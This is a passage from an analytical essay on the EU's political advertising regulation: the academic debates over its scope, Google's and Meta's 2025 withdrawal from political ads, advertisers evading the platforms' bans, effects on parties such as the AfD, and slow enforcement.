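A year after the commentary, several of the same researchers raised the opposite concern, that the draft regulation covered too much. In *The EU is going too far with political advertising!*, Helberger, de Vreese and colleagues (2023) asked lawmakers to remove issue ads from it. The draft covered any message "liable to influence" voting or legislation. They argued that because ads exist to persuade, nobody can prove that one will not influence voters. The definition could cover a climate group's awareness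 campaign, or a Pepsi commercial that borrowed the imagery of street protests. Publishers faced large fines and, before elections, a 48-hour deadline for dealing with complaints. Since they earned next to nothing from a small organisation's ads, their safest choice would often be to remove them.

The European Union kept issue ads in the rules but narrowed the definition. A message must now be both designed and likely to influence the outcome, and the recitals require a "clear and substantial link" between the message and the outcome. Lawmakers also dropped Parliament's suggestion to include messages that merely influence public opinion on controversial issues. Deciding whether an ad qualifies means considering seven features, including its content, timing, sponsor and audience. The European Commission published its *Guidelines to support the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2025)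 on 8 October 2025, two days before the rules applied in full. Before then, van Drunen could not say whether the law covered a clothing company's ad that mentions climate change to sell sustainable jackets.

The opinion piece also proposed safeguards in case the rules still covered issue ads: publishers and authorities should have to prove that an ad was political, sponsors should have enough time to correct mistakes, and minor errors should not lead to removal. The final rules mostly left these safeguards out. The recitals describe removal as a last resort, but the binding text sets no minimum time for corrections. A publisher that cannot get missing information "without undue delay" has to stop the ad. The final rules also kept the 48-hour deadline, although smaller publishers only have to do their best to meet it.

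Helberger, de Vreese and van Drunen signed both the 2022 call for more monitoring and the 2023 warning about publishers' checks. The two are hard to combine, because a platform that searches harder for undeclared political ads will find more disguised campaigns but also stop more ads that are not political.

A narrower definition would ease the conflict. If the law covered only parties, candidates and campaign organisations, platforms could often go by the sponsor's identity and would not have to judge what a climate ad is designed to achieve. But it would also encourage a party's allies to run its campaign as issue ads, and platforms would still have to identify sponsors who used false names. Helberger and colleagues admitted that their safeguards might make it harder to act against disinformation campaigns and lobby groups posing as charities. They accepted that risk to protect freedom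 of expression, which is defensible but not easy to reconcile with the earlier demand for systematic monitoring.

The EU required publishers to act only on manifest errors, which gave them less reason to police doubtful cases but meant they would miss well-disguised ads. A platform can also avoid the problem by refusing all political ads, as Meta and Google later did.

### Restricting data or banning unfair persuasion

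In their 2022 commentary, Van Drunen and colleagues objected most fundamentally to the limits on sensitive data, arguing that they restrict harmless targeting and miss manipulation. A person's political opinions are relevant to political advertising, and a party that represents a religious or ethnic minority has good reason to look for voters in that minority. But a campaign could exploit people's anxieties or personality traits without using any data on the sensitive list. The researchers thought the law should focus on how campaigns use data and whether an ad informs or misleads people.

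The final law restricts harmless targeting even more than the draft the researchers had criticised. In 2023, Helberger and colleagues still thought campaigns would probably be allowed to use sensitive data with consent, but the adopted text forbids this. Van Drunen notes that targeting can be an efficient way to find voters for the several small Dutch parties that represent ethnic or religious groups. He also suspects that the consent rules favour large parties and platforms, which are better able to collect data directly from people. The final law offers some protection against manipulation, because a campaign now needs consent to use any personal data. But a campaign that has consent may still use what it knows about a voter's fears.

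The case of Vlaams Belang shows why lawmakers might nevertheless prefer a broad ban. A minority party can use data to find its voters, but another party can use the same data to keep its own message from those voters. It is far easier for an authority to check which data a campaign used than whether the campaign used it fairly.

In *Towards Unfair Political Practices Law*, Helberger, Dobber and de Vreese (2021) explored how consumer law's standards of fairness could inform a law against unfair political practices. They observed that campaigns now use the same targeting tools as shops and buy them from the same companies. Voters, like consumers, know much less about the advertiser than the advertiser knows about them. Consumer law has long distinguished lawful advertising from unfair persuasion. A seller may not mislead customers, withhold information they need for a decision, or put undue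 psychological pressure on them. These rules explicitly exclude political advertising, partly because political speech has stronger protection.

A law on unfair political practices could cover cases that data rules miss. For example, a politician might promise jobless voters higher benefits without mentioning a plan to stop paying after six months. If the voters have consented to the use of suitable data, the ad can comply with every rule on targeting but might still break a ban on misleading omissions. However, a short ad leaves out nearly all of a party's programme, and somebody would have to decide which omissions mislead. In 2023, two of the three researchers warned about giving national authorities power over political ads in countries where parties and NGOs are already under pressure. A law on unfair political practices would give those authorities even more to judge.

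The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Impact Assessment Report* (2021) concluded that the EU could not treat political ads like commercial ones, because they are closely connected with elections, free expression and political pluralism. Transparency rules, by contrast, let parties say what they want and let voters and journalists judge it. They also leave room for national traditions. Germany, for example, bans political advertising in some periods and media, while the Netherlands has hardly regulated it.

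The Commission also needed a legal basis, because the EU has no general power to regulate elections. It can, however, harmonise national rules that obstruct trade between member states. The impact assessment described an online video made in the Netherlands with a political aim but no link to a party. The video would fall under the campaign rules of Ireland or Cyprus, but not Denmark's. Such differences force companies to check each country's law and prepare several versions of an ad. The online part of this market was worth over €100 million in 2019.

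The Amsterdam lawyers Van Drunen, Helberger and Ó Fathaigh doubted that this was a sufficient reason. In *The Beginning of EU Political Advertising Law* (2022), which examined the EU's powers over democratic processes, they called it arbitrary to treat differences in transparency rules as a problem for the internal market but not differences in other rules on political ads. They have a point, since an advertiser who works in several countries must still comply with each country's bans and spending limits. The final law kept the internal market as the basis for its transparency rules, but its targeting rules rely on the EU's power to protect personal data. That probably helps explain why the law regulates the data campaigns use and not the fairness of their persuasion.

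Critics outside Amsterdam also found transparency insufficient. *Regulating Political Advertising in the EU*, an article in the journal *eucrim*, argues that explicit consent means little if people cannot foresee what others will do with their data. To expose manipulation, a supervisor would need to compare the data collected from users with the ads they are shown, but the article acknowledges that such surveillance could be used for censorship. It also identifies a loophole that lets politicians avoid the rules by posting for free, as the German far-right politician Maximilian Krah did on TikTok. The loophole is largely deliberate. Van Drunen notes that unpaid political speech has the strongest protection, and a law that treated it as advertising would soon conflict with fundamental rights.

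### Deepfakes and foreign propaganda

The Political Advertising Regulation requires advertisers to disclose whether they used AI to target or deliver an ad, but not whether they used it to make one. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act covers disclosure of AI-made content. The Act was adopted in 2024 and set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for these rules. Anyone who uses AI professionally to create a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial, though a less intrusive notice is enough for obvious satire, fiction and art. Companies that offer AI systems must also ensure that software can recognise the output as artificial.

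A party that published the Amsterdam crucifixion joke would therefore have to label it, though an anonymous troll would presumably ignore the rule. The study of the Pelosi and Buma fakes suggests that even an accurate label might not prevent all the harm.

Enforcement is hardest when the sender is abroad. In 2021 Ó Fathaigh, Dobber, Zuiderveen Borgesius and the political scientist James Shires published a legal and political analysis of microtargeted propaganda by foreign actors, such as the divisive ads Russia aimed at Americans. The European Union has since restricted foreign sponsors, but only in the three months before a vote, unless national law is stricter. The restriction also depends on what sponsors declare about themselves, and a foreign state running a covert campaign is unlikely to identify itself.

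## What happened when the EU rules took effect?

In 2018, *Online Political Microtargeting* warned that intermediaries could refuse to deal with a political party. In autumn 2025, Google and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, stopped carrying any political ads in the EU, shortly before the Political Advertising Regulation began to apply in full on 10 October.

### Why the platforms left

Google announced its decision to stop running political ads in the EU on 14 November 2024. In *An update on political advertising in the European Union* (2024), its vice president Annette Kroeber-Riel wrote that the law's definition of political advertising covered too many issues for Google to identify such ads reliably at scale. Google also lacked reliable data on every local, regional and national election in 27 countries, and feared that technical guidance would arrive only months before the deadline.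 The guidelines came even later, only days before the deadline, when Google had already stopped running the ads.

Meta announced its own ban on 25 July 2025, and it took effect on 6 October. Meta's *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025) objected mainly to the limits on targeting, which it said would make ads less relevant to the people who saw them. The company said it could either offer a product that worked for neither advertisers nor users, with no guarantee that regulators would accept it, or stop running political ads in the EU.

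Politicians can still post for free on both companies' platforms, but the ad bans cover more than election campaigns. Meta also excludes ads on social issues, and Google's *Update to Political Content policy (September 2025)* (2025) excludes any ad that features a party or a sitting national politician. In 2023, Helberger and colleagues warned that publishers would find it safest to remove issue ads, which earn them little. Google and Meta applied the same reasoning to the parties' own ads.

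Google also closed its archive of European political ads. On 28 September 2025, the Irish technology writer Liz Carolan noticed that the political section of Google's ad library no longer listed any EU country. Users had been able to look up who paid for an ad, how much it cost and whom it targeted, according to 404 Media's *Google Just Removed Seven Years of Political Advertising History from 27 Countries*. The Irish Times (2025) described the change as deleting seven years of Irish political history, covering two general elections, two presidential campaigns and several referendums.

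"Deletion" may be too strong a word, because Google had promised to keep past election ads in its general ad library. The difference is small in practice, since that library has no keyword search and a researcher has to know an advertiser's name to find its ads. *Hungary's Online Political Advertising Market in Transition* (2026), a monitoring brief by the civil liberties organisation Liberties, adds that Google reclassified 60 to 70 percent of the ads it had once labelled political.

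### What the ad libraries showed

Fabio Votta, a researcher at ASCoR, called the platforms' withdrawal a disaster. In a November 2025 essay, republished as AlgoSoc's *What data reveals about Meta and Google's political ad ban* (2025), he argued that the withdrawal was also a crude answer to microtargeting, because most campaigns target voters in simple ways. Across 113 elections, the median share of a budget spent on ads with three or more targeting criteria was 7.06 percent. Campaigns most often used a single criterion, usually location.

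The figure comes from *Who Does(n't) Target You?* (Votta, Kruschinski and colleagues, 2024), a study by both Amsterdam institutes and a German co-author. It examined 2.5 million Facebook and Instagram ads that some 54,000 political advertisers ran in 95 countries between August 2020 and December 2022. The researchers counted one criterion for each choice an advertiser made that narrowed the audience. An ad for everyone in the country has no criteria. If the advertiser limits it to 18- to 25-year-olds in certain cities who have a certain interest, it has three.

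However, the global median is a poor guide to Europe. *Who Does(n't) Target You?* found that campaigns spent more on combining criteria in wealthier countries and under proportional representation. In slides from October 2023, Votta and colleagues reported the same for countries with stricter data protection laws. In 2018, the group had given proportional elections and strict privacy law as two of its three reasons for expecting less microtargeting in Europe. These correlations between countries do not support that expectation, but rich countries often also have proportional elections and strict privacy laws, so the data cannot show which of the three features matters.

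The slides also give a European figure that the essay omits. The European Parliament was then proposing to stop advertisers from combining more than four categories of personal data. Votta and colleagues estimated that this limit would affect 36.9 percent of ad spending in EU elections, or €5.3 million. A share of total spending mostly reflects large campaigns, whereas a median gives every election equal weight. The researchers may also have counted categories differently from criteria. Even so, at least for the EU, the estimate is hard to reconcile with the claim that elaborate targeting is rare.

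Counting criteria can also miss microtargeting as Dobber defined it, which depends on using data about individuals. A party can select people using a dozen data points of its own and upload the list to Facebook, where it counts as one criterion. In the draft results, the median campaign spent 16 percent of its budget on ads that used such lists or similar connections to the advertiser. In a later chapter on the same data, in *Who Do Parties Target?*, Votta, Kruschinski and colleagues (2026) still conclude that most campaigns use relatively simple criteria. That fairly describes the settings parties choose on Meta, but parties may know more about the voters they select than those settings show.

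Ad libraries have other gaps. They show an ad's text, its sponsor and roughly what it cost, but only if the advertiser declared it as political or the platform detected it. Meta's public library gives targeting details only for the last 7, 30 or 90 days. Only researchers approved by Meta could use the fuller data behind the 113-election study, and they had to analyse it on Meta's own system. Neither source shows whether an ad changed anyone's vote.

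The libraries are better at showing who spent money. Votta compared party spending on Meta since January 2022 in ten EU countries. In eight of them, centre-left and centre-right parties accounted for at least half of the spending, and in Germany and Denmark for 70 percent or more. But his two centre categories run from 2.5 to 7.5 on a ten-point left-right scale, and many of Europe's large parties fall within that range. Showing that the centre relied on ads more than its rivals would require comparing its share of spending with its share of the vote.

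### What replaced the libraries and the ads

The new law was supposed to provide better data than the platforms had provided. In the Dutch parliamentary election of October 2025, its first major test in the Netherlands, advertisers reported their own campaigns, for example through a website set up by media trade associations. Votta tracked 65 campaigns and found that advertisers had named the media they used for only 43 of them. The three largest of the other 22 cost over €3.2 million in total. One was the €2.4 million campaign of D66, the election's biggest spender.

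Most reports also lacked the ads themselves, the sources of any personal data and the definition of the audience. Some of these omissions may be legitimate, because a billboard or a television spot has no personal targeting to disclose. But if a party does not say where it advertised, nobody can tell whether it had to disclose any targeting.

Reporting had grown by the local elections of March 2026, for which Votta's *Political Ad Spend Tracker* lists 1,334 campaigns worth about €15.3 million. The total is partly guesswork because the publisher DPG Media gives only price brackets. Its top bracket covers everything above €10,000, so a campaign that cost €11,000 looks the same as one that cost €200,000.

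Votta also worried that politicians who can no longer buy ads will compete for attention with more extreme posts, which platforms' algorithms tend to spread. His example is a Dutch Facebook page that published racist AI-generated images and attacks on politicians. Journalists at the weekly *De Groene Amsterdammer* discovered that two far-right members of parliament ran it. By Votta's count, it had more total engagement than any other political page on Facebook, including those of national politicians, until the scandal forced the two to delete it.

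The page shows how far political content can spread without advertising, but it isn't evidence that the ban helped, since the page's owners could have posted the same images while other parties were buying ads. The Political Advertising Regulation would not have covered the owners' unpaid posts.

AI images were common in the local elections too. The University of Amsterdam's *New CampAIgn Tracker reveals 90% of AI election content has no label* (2026) describes a project by Votta and colleagues that collected such material. In the city of Lelystad they found 46 items, 37 of them from candidates of the far-right PVV. The AI Act's labelling duty did not yet apply in March, so omitting a label did not breach it.

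### Ads that evaded the bans

Political ads still appeared on Meta's platforms. In January 2026, 14 candidates from Fidesz, then Hungary's governing party, placed 181 ads on Facebook. Meta classified 19 as political and removed them. SeeCheck's *The Consequences of Meta's Political Ad Ban* reports that the other 162 avoided party branding and promoted surveys, local events, government initiatives or the candidates themselves.

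Meta identified some political ads only after they had run for a long time. The Liberties brief tracked 456 ads from 20 pages linked to Fidesz between 1 January and 11 February. Meta had classified 31 percent of them as political by 13 February and 71 percent by 16 February. Late enforcement gives an advantage to whichever party is more willing to ignore the ban, and the opposition party Tisza ran no ads over the same six weeks.

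Other advertisers concealed who they were. Three Facebook pages that looked like lifestyle or regional news outlets ran 1,257 ads with videos of the Hungarian justice minister, who was standing for parliament. Meta classified 45 of them as political. A page called Kutyakalandok ("dog adventures") promoted five AI-generated videos through 121 ads between 20 February and 10 April, two days before the election. Meta recognised all 121 as political, but according to Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap* (2026), when one ad ended, the page's operators nearly always published the same video again within a day.

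Cyprus had similar problems before its election in May. In *EU Political Ad Rules Leave Elections Open to Foreign Manipulation* (2026), Carolan describes how Cypriot researchers searched the ad libraries for the names of parties and all 753 candidates. They found at least 2,457 ads that had passed Meta's checks, and Meta had removed less than 1 percent of them while they were running. One candidate continued to advertise after 19 violations. 687 takedown notices appeared within 30 hours of the researchers' meeting with Meta. Two people had done the research in about a month each, so a company of Meta's size could evidently have detected the ads itself.

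University of Amsterdam researchers checked about 7,000 Dutch-language ads by hand before the March local elections and found more than 500 from parties or candidates (Dutch News, *Meta's own ban on political advertising "is not working"*). Votta said that accounts can identify themselves to Meta as political parties, which should make their ads easy to recognise. In Ireland, politicians were still advertising on Meta in September 2026, and Meta rejected such ads when someone alerted it to them (The Irish Times, *Politician advertisements continue on Meta despite ban introduced last year*, 2026).

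While these ads got through, Meta blocked others unrelated to any campaign. The Croatian fact-checking organisation Faktograf told SeeCheck that Meta initially approved none of its ads after the ban. Meta later accepted most of those on domestic and European politics, but rejected every ad for articles about Donald Trump's threats towards Greenland.

Both kinds of error probably have the same cause. Meta mostly judges the content of each ad, so it can let through a candidate who avoids slogans and block a fact-checker who mentions Trump. Google verifies advertisers' identities, and the Cypriot researchers found only one advertiser that had broken Google's ban, with 15 ads. Identity checks are less useful once an ad is running. In Hungary, researchers reported 15 ads to Google that were nearly identical to ones Meta had already removed, and Alliance4Europe says Google took down none of them.

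The bans still reduced political advertising considerably in at least one country. In the German state of Saxony-Anhalt, only a few hundred ads mentioning the main parties got past the bans before the September 2026 election. They reached few people, and hardly any came from official campaigns. But ads that run as non-political come with no information about their targeting or cost, so the public now knows less about the remaining ads than it knew about political ads before the law.

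### Did the far right gain?

That account of Saxony-Anhalt comes from *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU's political ad regulation* (2026) by Who Targets Me, an organisation that tracks political ads. The group argues that the law favoured Germany's far-right AfD by removing a tool its rivals depended on. German parties and other political actors spent around €14 million on online ads before the federal election of February 2025. The AfD spent roughly €385,000, or 2.75 percent of the total. The Greens spent about ten times as much as the AfD, and the CDU and SPD about five times as much each. The AfD relied instead on free posts and a large network of supporters, which the ban left intact.

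These figures show which parties lost access to ads, but not how many votes the ads had been winning. The AfD finished second in February 2025, ahead of the SPD and the Greens. Votta found that parties with a larger share of ad spending tend to have a larger share of the vote, but he attributes this to large parties having more money, since research finds that political ads have relatively small effects. If the ads won few votes, the other parties cannot have lost many when the ads disappeared.

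The loss also depends on what parties did with the money they saved. In *Mit ihrem Verbot helfen Meta und Google der AfD* (2026), a commentary for the German news site Netzpolitik, Ingo Dachwitz reports that campaigners in three states moved their budgets to regional media companies and cinemas. The campaigners also told the site that events and posters had become more important again. If those methods work about as well as Facebook ads, the AfD's rivals lost little.

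To measure the effect on votes, researchers would need to estimate how Saxony-Anhalt would have voted if the ads had continued. The bans started across the EU at almost the same time, so no German state still had the ads and could serve as a comparison. Researchers could compare places where parties had advertised heavily with places where they had not, before and after autumn 2025. They would still have to rule out other reasons why support for the AfD changed more in some places than in others.

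The argument also doesn't apply to every country. *The Houdini Ads*, by Krekó and Molnár, reports that Fidesz spent more on social media ads before the 2024 European elections than any other party in the EU. A strictly enforced ban would have taken that tool away from a nationalist governing party. How a ban affects the balance between parties depends on which parties were advertising and which obey it.

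Dachwitz agrees that the AfD benefits, because platforms reward posts that provoke strong reactions, but he and Who Targets Me disagree about who is responsible. Who Targets Me blames lawmakers for adding targeting limits to a law that it says should have been mainly about transparency. It thinks a narrower law would probably have kept the platforms in the market. Dachwitz blames the companies, which banned the ads instead of complying. He recalls a former Facebook employee's account of a 2014 plan to make politicians too dependent on the platform's ads to regulate it, and sees the ban as a continuation of that strategy.

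The platforms' statements only partly support Who Targets Me. Meta objected to the limits on targeting, but Google's announcement did not mention them, and its complaint about the definition of political advertising would apply equally to a law that only required transparency. Google had also stopped political ads in France, Canada and Brazil because of earlier rules there. Dachwitz's story about 2014 is weak evidence of Meta's motives eleven years later. A simpler explanation is that leaving made commercial sense, even if the rules were workable. Votta expects the platforms to lose hardly any revenue, while breaking the law could bring heavy fines.

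### Slow enforcement and a pilot repository

National governments have been slow to enforce the law. When a Hungarian media organisation asked the justice ministry which authority was responsible and what penalties applied, the ministry replied in January 2026 that it held no data on the matter. In the Netherlands, the bill to implement the regulation was still before parliament in June, according to a parliamentary committee's report, *Uitvoeringswet verordening transparantie en gerichte politieke reclame* (2026). The European data protection authorities were in the early stages of drafting their guidelines on targeting when they consulted interested parties in March, according to the EDPB's *Report on stakeholder event on processing of personal data* (2026).

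The public repository, which is meant to replace the platforms' separate archives, is also unfinished. The European Commission adopted the repository's data format in April 2026 and opened a pilot version on 12 October, a year after the rules took full effect. In *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*, the Commission gives no date for the first full version and says only that publishers should have enough notice to prepare.

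Even when the repository is finished, it may contain few ads from Google and Meta as long as they refuse political ads. Liberties therefore wants it to include ads that platforms reject or remove under their bans. That would preserve a record of the Kutyakalandok videos, but not of the many ads that Meta never recognised as political.

On 4 November 2026, Michael McGrath, the EU commissioner responsible for the law, invited interested parties to Brussels to discuss their first experiences with it. The aims in the European Commission's *Implementation dialogue on the application of the Political Advertising Regulation* (2026) included making the law clearer and easier to comply with. Google and Meta had both found it lacking in both respects. The Commission does not appear to have published any outcome by early December. Who Targets Me doubts that the two companies would return to political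 advertising in the EU even if the law changed.
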